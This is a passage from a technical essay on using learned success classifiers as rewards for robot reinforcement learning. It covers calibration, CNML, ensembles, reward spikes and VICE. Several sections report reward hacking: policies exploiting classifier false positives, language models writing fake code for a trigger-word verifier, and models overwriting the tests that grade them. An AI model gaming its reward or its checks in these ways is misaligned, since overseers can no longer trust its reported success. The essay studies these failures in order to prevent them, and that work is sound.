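Images don't meet the last condition because pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to a camera-based classifier. It is more relevant to inputs such as joint speeds and forces, which can go well beyond their recorded values. The theorem also doesn't specify which class the classifier becomes certain of. In some directions that class is failure, so the policy isn't rewarded for moving in those directions.

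Distance in the theorem means distance between inputs, and an image of the plug beside the socket is almost the same, pixel by pixel, as an image of an insertion. The spurious feature and the missing failure examples explain a confident error on that image better than the theorem does.

Temperature scaling cannot undo the effect, because a logit that grows without limit still does so after division by a constant. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored examples. Far from all of those examples, the outputs fade to zero and every class gets nearly the same probability. For image classifiers, Hein and colleagues instead added noise images to the training set and trained the network to give low confidence to them and to the nearby images it classified most confidently. This also lowered its confidence on unrelated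 photographs, with little change in test error. However, noise looks nothing like a near-miss, so the plug robot's classifier would still need real failure examples.

### Recent tests of calibration under shift

*Distribution shift* means that a classifier's inputs differ from its training data. Hekler and colleagues tested three older and three newer image classifiers on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it, most of them artificially corrupted. Shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy. This took the older networks, which included a ResNet, from overconfident to extremely overconfident, but it brought the newer ones closer to being calibrated because they had started out underconfident. On a newly collected version of ImageNet, the ECE of the older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051, and the ECE of the newer ones fell by 0.022 to 0.037.

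Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary images, cutting the ECE of one newer network from 0.094 to 0.016. Under the two most severe levels of corruption, it raised another newer network's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034, probably because it had removed the underconfidence that offset the shift. HIL-SERL's encoder is a small ResNet, so it is likely to behave more like the older networks than the newer ones.

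A study of satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), found much the same. A temperature fitted on clear images barely changed the ECE on cloudy ones (0.403 with it, 0.400 without). Replacing the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can become less certain far from its training data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud.

If the developer knows what the new inputs will look like, they can also give more weight to the held-out frames that resemble them. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes that this requires the old data to cover every kind of new input. For example, weighting can't help if none of the held-out frames shows the plug beside the socket.

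*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 420 models trained on eight tasks with realistic shifts such as new hospital scanners. For single models, adding a small number of unrelated images, here photographs of textures, to the calibration data helped most. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and averaging several models helped further. Without any calibration step, label smoothing combined with a penalty on confident outputs gave the best-calibrated probabilities under shift. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar images.

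In all these studies, the researchers chose the shifted images in advance. A policy is trained to reach the states with the highest scores, so a classifier that is well calibrated on average under shift may still be badly overconfident in the states the policy reaches.

### MURAL and conditional normalised maximum likelihood

Overconfidence can also prevent a policy from learning anything. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a two-dimensional maze. The agent starts in the top left corner, the user supplies examples of success in the bottom right corner, and the states the agent visits serve as negative examples. This is the set-up of VICE, the method introduced in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu and colleagues).

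An ordinary classifier trained to convergence perfectly separates the examples in the two corners, with a sharp boundary between them. Every state the agent can reach then gets a reward close to zero, which gives the agent no direction to follow. Weight decay and early stopping make the reward smoother, but it has misleading peaks and doesn't accurately mark the goal. Li and colleagues' alternative gives unvisited states an intermediate reward that rises towards the goal.

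Their method is based on *conditional normalised maximum likelihood* (CNML). To score a state s, it asks how well each label would fit:

1. Add s to the training data as a success, fit the classifier, and let p₁ be its probability of success at s.
2. Add s as a failure instead, fit the classifier again, and let p₀ be its probability of failure at s.
3. The reward is p₁/(p₁ + p₀).

In the two-frame example, labelling the state x = 4 a success is consistent with the existing examples, so p₁ approaches 1. Labelling it a failure conflicts with the success at x = 1, but the best fit (w ≈ −0.24) still gives p₀ = 0.72. The CNML score is therefore 1/1.72 = 0.58, while the ordinary classifier with w = 5 gives more than 0.99999999. At x = 1, a failure label directly contradicts the existing example, so p₀ is only 1/3 and the score is 0.75. The real success now scores higher than the unseen state, which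 no temperature could achieve.

Zhou and Levine (2020), in *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, explain that the CNML formula minimizes worst-case *regret*, the extra log loss of a prediction compared with the best classifier chosen with the new point's label known. CNML makes the regret equal for both labels. Raising the probability of one label would increase the regret for the other, so no other prediction has a smaller maximum regret.

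They also warn that CNML can be too cautious. A very flexible network can fit either label to almost any new point, so the score is close to 0.5 even where the training data should determine the label. Penalising large weights reduces this effect because the network can no longer freely change its prediction at each new point.

Exact CNML is too slow for reinforcement learning because it needs two complete fits for every state. Li and colleagues use *meta-learning*, which looks for starting weights that adapt to a new problem with little further training. From n training points they make 2n practice problems, each adding a second copy of one point, labelled as either a success or a failure. They train the starting weights so that a single gradient step nearly solves each problem. To score a new state, the algorithm takes one step for each label and normalises the resulting probabilities.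 This takes less than 0.01 seconds per state, compared with 15 to 21 seconds for exact CNML. A round of policy training with 1,000 new states takes 39 to 74 seconds instead of four to six hours.

#### The link to visit counts

If the classifier has an independent parameter for every state, CNML reduces to counting. Suppose a state appears G times among the success examples and the policy has visited it N times. Adding a success gives p₁ = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1), and adding a failure gives p₀ = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). The reward is therefore (G + 1)/(N + G + 2). For a state outside the success examples, this is 1/(N + 2), which is 0.5 before the first visit, 0.33 after one visit and 0.08 after ten. Many exploration methods add a bonus that shrinks similarly with the number of visits.

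A neural network also generalises between similar states, so new states that resemble successes get more reward than other new states. Li and colleagues tested whether this matters by training CNML without the success examples and adding its output to an ordinary classifier's reward as a novelty bonus. This combination performed poorly. In another test, they shuffled the maze's coordinates so that similar inputs no longer meant nearby places. MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, but did better in the original maze.

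#### Experimental results

Li and colleagues compared MURAL with VICE and several exploration methods on seven simulated tasks: two mazes, three robot-arm tasks (pushing, picking up a ball and opening a door), a four-legged robot in a maze, and a robotic hand moving an object. Each task came with 150 success examples. MURAL outperformed the earlier methods on all seven and did at least as well as a hand-written reward based on distance to the goal. VICE often got stuck at points near the goal in straight-line distance but on the wrong side of a wall. MURAL explored more widely, but had visited only about 70% of the maze when it converged.

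The results are good evidence that CNML helps exploration. But the classifiers in these experiments took coordinates as input, such as the positions of the gripper and the object, so the results provide little evidence about whether CNML would protect a camera-based classifier from spurious features.

### Optimism with a frozen classifier

MURAL deliberately gives unfamiliar states an optimistic reward, which is safe only because the reward falls as the policy visits them. If the policy visits a new state 100 times and the classifier is updated after every visit, the rewards 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to about 4.2. If the classifier is frozen, the reward stays at 0.5 and the total is 50. Inserting the plug gives a reward of 0.98 once and ends the episode, so a policy trained on the raw probabilities could collect more reward by staying in unfamiliar states.

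An output of 0.5 for new states can be optimistic or cautious, depending on how the developer turns it into a reward. With a threshold of 0.8, a frozen CNML classifier would be cautious and give new states no reward. This would remove the policy's incentive to explore, but HIL-SERL's demonstrations and corrections already guide the robot towards the goal.

Updating the classifier removes the need for labelled failures, as Luo and colleagues point out, but some of the visited states it treats as failures are real successes. Under the counting formula, a state with ten success examples and 100 visits scores only 0.10. MURAL limits this problem by training on equal numbers of successes and visited states.

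### Pessimistic rewards and ensembles

The opposite approach is to withhold reward wherever the classifier is unreliable. *Rank2Reward* (2024), which learns a robot's reward from videos of experts, penalises the policy for visiting states that the experts rarely visit. *RARM* (2026) compares the robot's attempt with a single successful demonstration and rewards only forward progress that it confidently identifies. It outperformed rewards based on raw similarity, both in simulation and on real robots, and performed worse without the confidence requirement.

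A more general way to estimate reliability is to train an *ensemble*, several classifiers that differ in their random starting weights or training data, and treat disagreement as a warning. The developer can subtract the standard deviation of the scores from their mean, or take the lowest score. For an ensemble of three, the rewards might be:

| Camera frame | Scores | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
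|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug fully inserted | 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Plug beside the socket, two classifiers rely on the shadow | 0.99, 0.95, 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Plug beside the socket, all three rely on the shadow | 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

*Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025) uses a stricter rule, which sets the reward to the mean if the standard deviation is below a threshold and to zero otherwise. This rule only makes sense if rewards are never negative, and Xu and Denil state the same condition for their own gate for unreliable rewards. If the rewards are log-probabilities, zero is the highest possible reward, so the policy would learn to seek out the states that the rule is meant to exclude.

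Pessimism also penalises unfamiliar successes. If every recorded insertion came from the left, the ensemble's members may disagree about an insertion from the right, and the lower reward will make the policy less likely to learn it.

#### When the members share an error

Disagreement among the classifiers in an ensemble is a poor warning of unreliable scores far from the training data. Suppose five classifiers in the two-frame example have weights of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Near the boundary, at x = 0.2, their scores range from 0.65 to 0.80. At x = 4, where they have no training data, their scores all exceed 0.99999, so they agree more closely than they do near the boundary.

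Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found the same weakness in reward models for language models. They pretrained five networks with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. The models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data but disagreed about the outputs of a policy trained on one of them. Ensembles helped, especially if their members differed in pretraining. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the summaries chosen by a single reward model above the original policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for ensembles whose members did not.

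All the members of the ensemble shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in a chat assistant's training data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of its answers did. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to the policy moving toward outputs on which every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong way. A robotics developer who trains several small heads on one pretrained encoder, as would be natural with HIL-SERL, gets the less diverse kind of ensemble. If the heads also learn from the same ten insertions, they can all come to rely on the same shadow.

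In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) calculate how much correlated errors reduce the value of an ensemble. If J members have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J), the same as for the mean of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members. In one of their tests, four language-model judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones.

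They also compared ways of combining five judges, which had to pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Of these problems, 44 had at least one correct answer. The best single judge picked a correct answer for 9 problems, the plain mean for 12, and the mean with an uncertainty penalty for 13. The one-problem difference between the two means could easily be due to chance.

Averaging more reward models in an ensemble removes only the errors that differ between them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on a growing ensemble approaches the best possible policy if the models' errors average to zero. If the models share a bias, the policy approaches the best policy for the biased reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports this kind of failure in practice. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother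 than using one, but late in training the reward kept rising while the language model's accuracy on maths problems fell.

These results, from language models, look less favourable to ensembles than Roschewitz and colleagues' finding that ensembles are among the best ways to improve calibration under shift. This is probably because training a policy in effect searches for errors that all the ensemble members share, whereas switching to a new hospital scanner does not.

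Analyzing the members' scores cannot rule out an error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by substitution. If the true quality of every output changed by some amount and every member's error changed by the opposite amount, all the scores would stay the same. Detecting a shared error requires a measurement from outside the ensemble, such as a person's label or, for the plug robot, an electrical test of whether the plug makes contact.

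## Reward spikes and how a policy finds them

An electrical test measures what the plug robot's operator wants, but the policy trains only on the classifier's score. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe this kind of situation by giving every state two rewards, a *true reward* that reflects the designers' intentions and an *observed reward* that the agent receives. These two rewards allow a more exact definition of a reward spike.

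### Defining a reward spike

A set of states is a reward spike if it meets three conditions:

- The observed reward in all of these states is high enough to count as success, for example at least 0.8.
- The true reward in all of them is zero.
- The robot can reach the set reliably from its usual starting positions.

The last condition depends partly on the size of the set. Suppose the shadow fools the classifier anywhere in a patch 10 mm wide. An arm that repeats its movements to within 1 mm can return there reliably, but it would hit a patch 0.1 mm wide only occasionally.

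Random errors, steep boundaries and badly specified goals can all produce the same score of 0.98 as a spike:

| Situation | Operator's label | Does the plug work? | Score on a return visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward spike | Failure | No | 0.98 again |
| Random error | Failure | No | Usually low |
| Steep but correct boundary | Success | Yes | 0.98 again |
| Badly specified goal | Success | No | 0.98 again |

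*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies errors in verifiers, the programs or models that check a language model's answers during training, as a success classifier does. It calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or the wording of the answer. A frozen classifier's errors are systematic because it gives the same image the same score every time. Camera noise adds a random part, mainly for images near the threshold. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes the same distinction for software tests. A faulty test accepts the same wrong program on every attempt, whereas most studies of noisy rewards flip the result independently each time.

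A correct score can also jump suddenly. If a plug clicks into place over the last millimetre, the score may jump from 0.02 to 0.98 because the true reward jumps too. The policy gets little guidance from this jump but cannot exploit it. A false spike can also rise gradually, so a plot of the classifier's scores is not enough to identify one unless someone also labels the states.

When a goal is badly specified, the reward is exactly what the developer asked for. Everitt and colleagues recall an agent in a boat-racing game that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. In the plug task, an operator who labels every flush plug a success will get a classifier that rewards a flush plug with a bent pin. Everitt and colleagues count bad specification as a kind of reward corruption. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifiers,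 separates it from verifier error because a better judge cannot fix it. A developer can tell the two apart by showing the rewarded frame to the operator, because the classifier is wrong if the operator calls the frame a failure.

### Random errors

If a classifier randomly accepts 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, the average reward is 0.1 for a failure and 0.8 for a success. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but success still gets the higher reward. In general, the gap is one minus the sum of the two error rates, so learning can continue as long as they add up to less than 100%. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), language models trained with random errors reached a peak test score of 0.892 when both rates were 5% and 0.851 when both were 40%.

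A developer who knows the two rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) replaces each observed reward with a value chosen so that the average is correct. With the rates above, an observed 1 becomes 1.29 and an observed 0 becomes −0.14, so failures average 0 and successes average 1. The paper proves that a standard algorithm, Q-learning, still converges to the best policy, although it may need about twice as much data in this case. The correction would make a spike worse, because the classifier outputs 1 there on every visit and the policy would get 1.29 each time.

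Random errors do more damage when a classifier scores every frame. Suppose an episode lasts up to 200 steps, the first positive ends it, and the discount factor is 0.99. Without errors, a policy that completes the task at step 120 has a return of 0.30 and an idle policy has a return of 0. With a random false-positive rate of 1% per frame, the returns are 0.55 and 0.49. The advantage of completing the task falls from 0.30 to 0.05, so training requires far more experience to detect it. Random errors still give the policy no incentive to seek out any particular failure.

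### The exploitation argument

The case for expecting a policy to exploit its classifier has four premises:

1. The classifier has false positives.
2. The policy can reach some of them.
3. Reaching them pays at least as well as doing the task.
4. Training makes whatever pays more frequent.

If all four premises hold, training will make false positives more frequent, possibly at the expense of real successes. The evidence is stronger for some premises than for others.

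### How likely false positives are

If a classifier has a 1% false-positive rate per frame and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 63% over 100 failure frames and 87% over 200 (1 − 0.99ⁿ for n frames).

Developers can require several high scores in a row before giving a reward. If the false positive rate is 1% per frame and errors are independent, the probability of five consecutive false positives somewhere in 200 frames is about 2 in 100 million. But errors tend to persist across neighbouring frames. If the overall rate is still 1% but each false positive has a 90% chance of being followed by another, 19% of failed episodes contain a false positive and 13% contain five in a row. The rule mainly removes brief errors that occur while the robot is moving. A policy that has learned to hold the plug still under the shadow gets as many high scores as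 the rule requires.

A lower verifier error rate does not always mean less exploitation. Egashira and colleagues trained language models to add and subtract decimals, using a verifier that also accepted wrong answers within a margin on either side of the correct one. Accuracy rose, then levelled off below its normal value because almost every answer earned full reward. When the verifier accepted wrong answers on only one side, the initial false-positive rate was lower but the final accuracy was worse. The researchers suggest that the one-sided margin pushed the models towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

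### Whether the policy can reach them

A policy first finds a spike by exploring. HIL-SERL's longer training runs last two and a half hours, enough for about 900 ten-second episodes. If exploration reaches a spike in one episode out of 1,000, the chance of finding it at least once is 59%. A log-probability reward can also guide the policy to a spike by rising gradually towards it, while a thresholded reward stays the same until the robot reaches the spike.

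Finding a spike once is often not enough, as Egashira and colleagues showed with another set of verifiers, which accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "python", the models learned to write imitation code with made-up outputs, and accuracy collapsed. When it was "Certainly", they learned to open with that word and then usually did the sum correctly. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 0.6% for "python" and 64.3% for "Certainly", against 85.6% for a correct verifier.

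Egashira and colleagues then tested many three-token phrases as triggers. Initially common phrases that appeared with wrong answers caused a collapse. Rare phrases that appeared with wrong answers became even rarer, because the models also earned reward for correct answers and shifted towards those. Rare phrases that appeared with correct answers became more common, and accuracy levelled off.

This suggests that a spike's position relative to the real goal matters. As the plug robot's policy improved, it would visit a spike in a far corner of the workspace less often and a spike beside the socket more often, because it keeps passing near the socket as it learns to insert the plug. Limits on the gripper's movement can exclude the far corner but not the area around the socket.

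### What a false positive pays

If a positive classification does not end the episode, the robot can collect the reward again at every step. A reward of 1 held for 150 steps at a discount factor of 0.99 gives a return of (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 78. If a real insertion ends the episode with a single reward of 1, the robot gets a far higher return by holding the plug beside the socket and collecting the false reward. If a real insertion also gives a reward at every step, the robot gets a higher return from whichever state it reaches earlier. In a 200-step episode, a spike reached at step 50 gives a discounted return of 47 from the start of the episode, compared with 17 for a real success at step 120.

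Ending the episode at the first positive stops the policy from collecting the reward repeatedly, but an earlier positive is still worth more. With a discount factor of 0.99, a false positive at step 20 is worth 0.99²⁰, or 0.82, while a true success at step 120 is worth 0.99¹²⁰, or 0.30. Even if the robot triggers the false positive in only 37% of attempts and gets nothing in the rest, its expected return is higher than from a certain true success. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 narrows the gap to 0.98 against 0.89, but the false positive is still worth more.

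A policy can exploit a false positive even if its reward is lower than the reward for completing the task. Early in training, the policy may never have completed the task, so a false positive only has to give more reward than everything else the policy has tried. Including demonstrations in the training batches helps because real successes then compete with false positives from the start.

### How one false reward spreads

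In Q-learning, each update moves the estimate Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s part of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. At the end of an episode, the target is just r.

Suppose the robot reaches a spike once by chance, after four steps, and gets a reward of 1, which ends the episode. The algorithm stores the episode and replays its steps in order, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. All estimates start at zero.

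| Replays | First step | Second step | Third step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Many | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

After four replays, every step towards the spike looks worthwhile, although the robot has reached it only once. A neural network also raises its estimates for similar states, so the policy starts to favour actions that lead towards the spike from positions the robot has never tried.

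If the error was random, the robot usually gets no reward when it returns, and the estimates fall again. At a spike the error repeats, so the robot gets another reward of 1, which makes a third visit more likely.

Whether training amplifies a repeatable error depends on how the error's reward compares with what the policy already earns. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that accepted a trigger word only half the time, and the model did not exploit it. They also describe faulty software tests that inflated the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems, and the share of false positives did not grow over 800 training steps. When models could overwrite the tests that graded them, only two of eight learned to do so. In robotics, policies that Singh and colleagues trained with frozen classifiers failed on all three real tasks. This shows how severe the failure can be, but not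 how often the full chain occurs.

### The Assemble-Nut experiment

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, describe a policy that collected more and more predicted reward over five training runs without once completing its task. The task, Assemble-Nut, requires a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The reward came from Qwen3-VL-8B, a pretrained vision-language model that takes video frames and a written instruction and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure. The researchers queried the model at every step and did not end the episode when it output 1.

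The model's error rates may explain this. On clips from demonstrations, it scored 5.3% of failures as successes but recognised only 0.6% of real successes, so an unfinished task was almost nine times as likely to be rewarded as a finished one. At a 5.3% false positive rate, a policy would receive about five false rewards in a 100-step episode without any learning. Assemble-Nut is therefore a clear example of exploitation but a weak test of whether false positives can draw a policy away from a success that the classifier rewards properly.

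#### Rewriting the instruction

The researchers' remedy, Demo2Reward, changes the instruction and leaves the vision-language model as it is:

1. A person labels the frames of a few demonstrations, three per task in simulation and ten on the real robot. The software cuts each demonstration into clips that all begin at the start and end at different frames.
2. A second vision-language model receives a demonstration, the current instruction, its error rates and five misjudged clips, and writes a new instruction.
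3. The new instruction replaces the old one if it has a higher value of TNR + 0.01 × TPR, where TNR is the share of failures classified correctly and TPR is the share of successes classified correctly.
4. After 100 rounds in each of ten separate searches, the best instruction becomes the fixed prompt for policy training.

Because successes carry so little weight, reducing false positives by more than one percentage point outweighs any loss of true positives. An instruction that always leads to an output of 0 would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. A search that finds such an instruction rarely moves on to a better one, so the method runs several searches.

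| Task | False positives before | False positives after | True positives before | True positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| PickPlace-Can | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

These rates come from the demonstrations used in the search, so the zeros do not show that false positives disappear on new behaviour. The trained policies are better evidence. In PickPlace-Can, the policy trained with the original instruction did poorly, even though that instruction recognised every success. Demo2Reward's instruction missed almost a third of the successes but produced a better policy. In NutAssembly-Square, the new instruction also produced a better policy, even though it missed far more successes than the old one.

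Demo2Reward also beat the other vision-language reward models on four simulated tasks, including Assemble-Nut, and raised success rates by up to 40%. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward did about as well as a hand-written success test, and after about 100 episodes its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. In these comparisons, the researchers queried the model only once, at the end of each episode. The policy therefore had far fewer chances to trigger a false positive than in the first Assemble-Nut experiment, so the improvement over that experiment is not all due to the new instruction.

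The method can also write a spurious feature into the instruction. One instruction for closing a box required the box to be off the table, and one for pushing a mug under a coffee machine required a green dot to be visible. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instructions could overfit if the scene changes after the demonstrations. A developer can spot the green dot by reading the instruction, which is an advantage over a classifier trained on images.

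### False positives and false negatives

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that false positives harm learning more than false negatives do. They studied video-game agents that received a reward for reaching the goal and extra rewards for following written instructions along the way. A vision-language model calculated the extra rewards from the similarity between the agent's recent behaviour and the current instruction.

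In their theoretical argument, Huang and colleagues treat the extra reward as an estimate of how valuable a state is. Errors in this estimate widen the gap between the learned policy and the best one. Huang and colleagues can bound the effect of underestimates, which matter along the best policy's path. Overestimates matter along the learned policy's path, which shifts towards overestimated states and may lead to more of them. Huang and colleagues derive no bound for this feedback loop. That is a good reason to worry more about false positives, but it does not prove that every false positive is worse than every false negative.

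In experiments, the extra rewards often hurt performance. In Crafter, a survival game, an agent without them scored 16.8, and one with rewards from a model called Pixl2R scored 9.4. On test data, 98% of Pixl2R's positive classifications in Crafter had been correct. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game, agents collected reward for falling off cliffs.

To isolate the effect of false positives, Huang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model's rewards in Montezuma's Revenge with simulated ones based on the agent's true position. All four agents below also had a bonus for exploring new states. The learning speed score is higher when the agent starts reaching the exit earlier.

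| Extra rewards | Learning speed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small rewards for getting near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Rewards for instructions completed in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Agents rewarded for following the instructions in any order tended to fixate on the last one, walking to the door, without first collecting the key. Agents given no extra rewards, which is equivalent to a false-negative rate of 100%, did better in this game than agents given either kind of false positive.

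In another comparison, Huang and colleagues either removed a percentage of the correct rewards or added a one-off reward of 0.1 to the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false positives did more damage, but this result is harder to interpret because a game has many more irrelevant states than correct rewards, so the same percentage produced many more false positives than missing rewards.

These agents also received a true reward for reaching the goal. The plug robot has no such reward, so a classifier that rejected every insertion would leave it with nothing to learn from. False negatives are more tolerable when they affect only some successes. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and training succeeded after a delay.

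The evidence that false positives do more harm than false negatives is weaker when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment from *Rate or Fate?* (2026) in which models learned to write programs. The final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, with the same gap between the average rewards for correct and incorrect programs in both cases. Without errors, the score was 20.8. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* found neither kind of error generally preferable. False positives seem to be much worse mainly when a policy can learn to trigger them.

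#### The BiMI reward

Huang and colleagues propose a reward called BiMI (binary mutual information), which reduces false positives but allows more false negatives. The agent receives it only once per instruction, when the similarity score clears a threshold that about 90% of correct examples pass. The reward is 1 − p, where p is that instruction's share of all threshold crossings in the previous round of training. If "climb the ladder" accounts for 60% of them, its reward falls to 0.4. BiMI subtracts p directly, without taking logarithms, which resembles the clipped linear reward that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* to reduce the noise in a discriminator's rewards.

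With Pixl2R, BiMI raised the score in Minigrid, a set of grid mazes, from 12.4 to 37.5. In Montezuma's Revenge, it raised the score only from 0.142 to 0.162. Adding an exploration bonus brought the score to 0.267, compared with 0.176 for the bonus without BiMI. In Crafter, the one-time reward alone raised the score from 9.4 to 10.7, but the full method lowered it to 8.0. Agents in Crafter have to repeat actions such as drinking water to survive, and BiMI reduces the reward for frequent instructions whether or not the agent is following them.

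The frequency penalty would not work for the plug robot because, with only one instruction, p is always 1 and the reward is always 0. The robot could still be trained with the threshold and the one-time reward, which would stop it from collecting reward repeatedly beside the socket but not from going there once.

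## Which failures the classifier is trained on

If the plug robot's classifier had been trained on labelled failures from beside the socket, the policy would have gained nothing by going there. The operator could have recorded such failures, but only if they had known in advance where the classifier would go wrong.

### Why a fixed set of failures runs out

Some developers try to anticipate the failures. *PAKT* (2026), a method that trains robots with the help of physical demonstrations, trains its classifier on about 1,500 success frames and 3,000 failure frames per task, then freezes it. The failure frames deliberately include near-misses, such as incomplete insertions and contact at the wrong slot.

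Even 3,000 frames cover few of the states a policy can reach. Suppose the plug can be anywhere in a cube 10 cm wide, at any of ten angles. At a resolution of 5 mm, there are 80,000 combinations of position and angle (20 × 20 × 20 × 10), so 3,000 frames would cover less than 4% of them even if each frame showed a different one. The classifier may generalise correctly to most of the rest, but a few errors would be enough for a policy to exploit. Singh and colleagues argue that only a set of failures covering the entire state space would rule out exploitation.

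The failures that matter also change during training. An untrained policy waves the plug in mid-air, while a half-trained one spends most of its time near the socket. After the operator labels one false positive, another state becomes the highest-scoring false positive, and the policy may move there. *ConRFT* (2025), which fine-tunes large robot policies with a success classifier, acknowledges this mismatch between the classifier's data and the policy's exploration as a limitation. The robot might settle on a gripper position that triggers a false positive.

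### How VICE works

Variational inverse control with events (VICE), the method that Fu and colleagues introduced, takes the failures from the policy itself:

1. A person supplies a set of success examples, which stays fixed.
2. The current policy acts, and the software records the states it visits.
3. The classifier trains to separate the success examples from the recorded states, all of which count as failures.
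4. The policy trains on a reward computed from the updated classifier.
5. The process repeats from step 2.

Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.98 to frames that show the plug beside the socket. Once the policy goes there, those frames enter the training set as failures. Each has a loss of 3.9, so the next round of training lowers their score and shrinks the false reward spike, without anyone having to notice or describe the error. Li and colleagues point out that the theory behind VICE also makes the policy's own states the correct source of failures, whereas a developer who picks another source has to guess.

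Like GAIL, VICE is a discriminator method, but its examples show only the outcome. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) takes its success examples from the last states of human demonstrations. It prefers VICE because the robot can then act differently from the person, as long as it ends up in similar states.

#### The discriminator formula

VICE's classifier has a special form:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s))

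Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, which the software can already compute. Only p, which represents success, has to be learned. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), and since D/(1 − D) equals p/π, this simplifies to log p − log π. The log p term rewards success, and the −log π term rewards actions the policy rarely takes, which keeps it exploring.

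For example, if p = 0.8 and the policy takes the action 20% of the time, D is 0.8 and the reward is log 4, or 1.39. If the policy later takes the action 80% of the time, D falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0, but p is still 0.8. An ordinary discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere contains no information about success, but in VICE, p can still contain that information. Singh and colleagues explain that log p converges to the log-probability of success.

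The derivation is approximate because the formula accounts for how often the policy takes each action but not how often it visits each state. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the failures are therefore a biased sample.

Fu and colleagues also let the developer specify whether success should happen at every step, at one particular step, or at least once. "At least once" suits the plug task, but it can turn many small errors into a large one. If the classifier assigns each of 100 failure frames a 2% probability of success, the formula for "at least once" gives 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

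#### VICE against a naive classifier

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a naive classifier, trained once on equal numbers of success states and states visited by a random policy. They used three simulated tasks: steering a point through a maze, walking a four-legged "ant" to a goal, and pushing an object with a robot arm. The maze and pushing tasks used camera images. They also trained policies on the true reward, which was 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The results below are final distances to the goal, averaged over five runs, with success rewarded at every step.

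| Task | Success examples | Naive classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant started 3 metres from its goal, so the naive classifier barely helped it. When the policy only had to succeed once, the ant ended 3.93 metres away, further than it began. The maze result is less clear, because the gap between the two methods is smaller than the variation between runs.

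VICE beat the true reward on two of the tasks, probably because its reward rises gradually towards the goal. That gradual rise could also explain part of its advantage over the naive classifier, so the distances alone do not show how much came from removing false positives.

### VICE-RAQ: asking a person about the highest score

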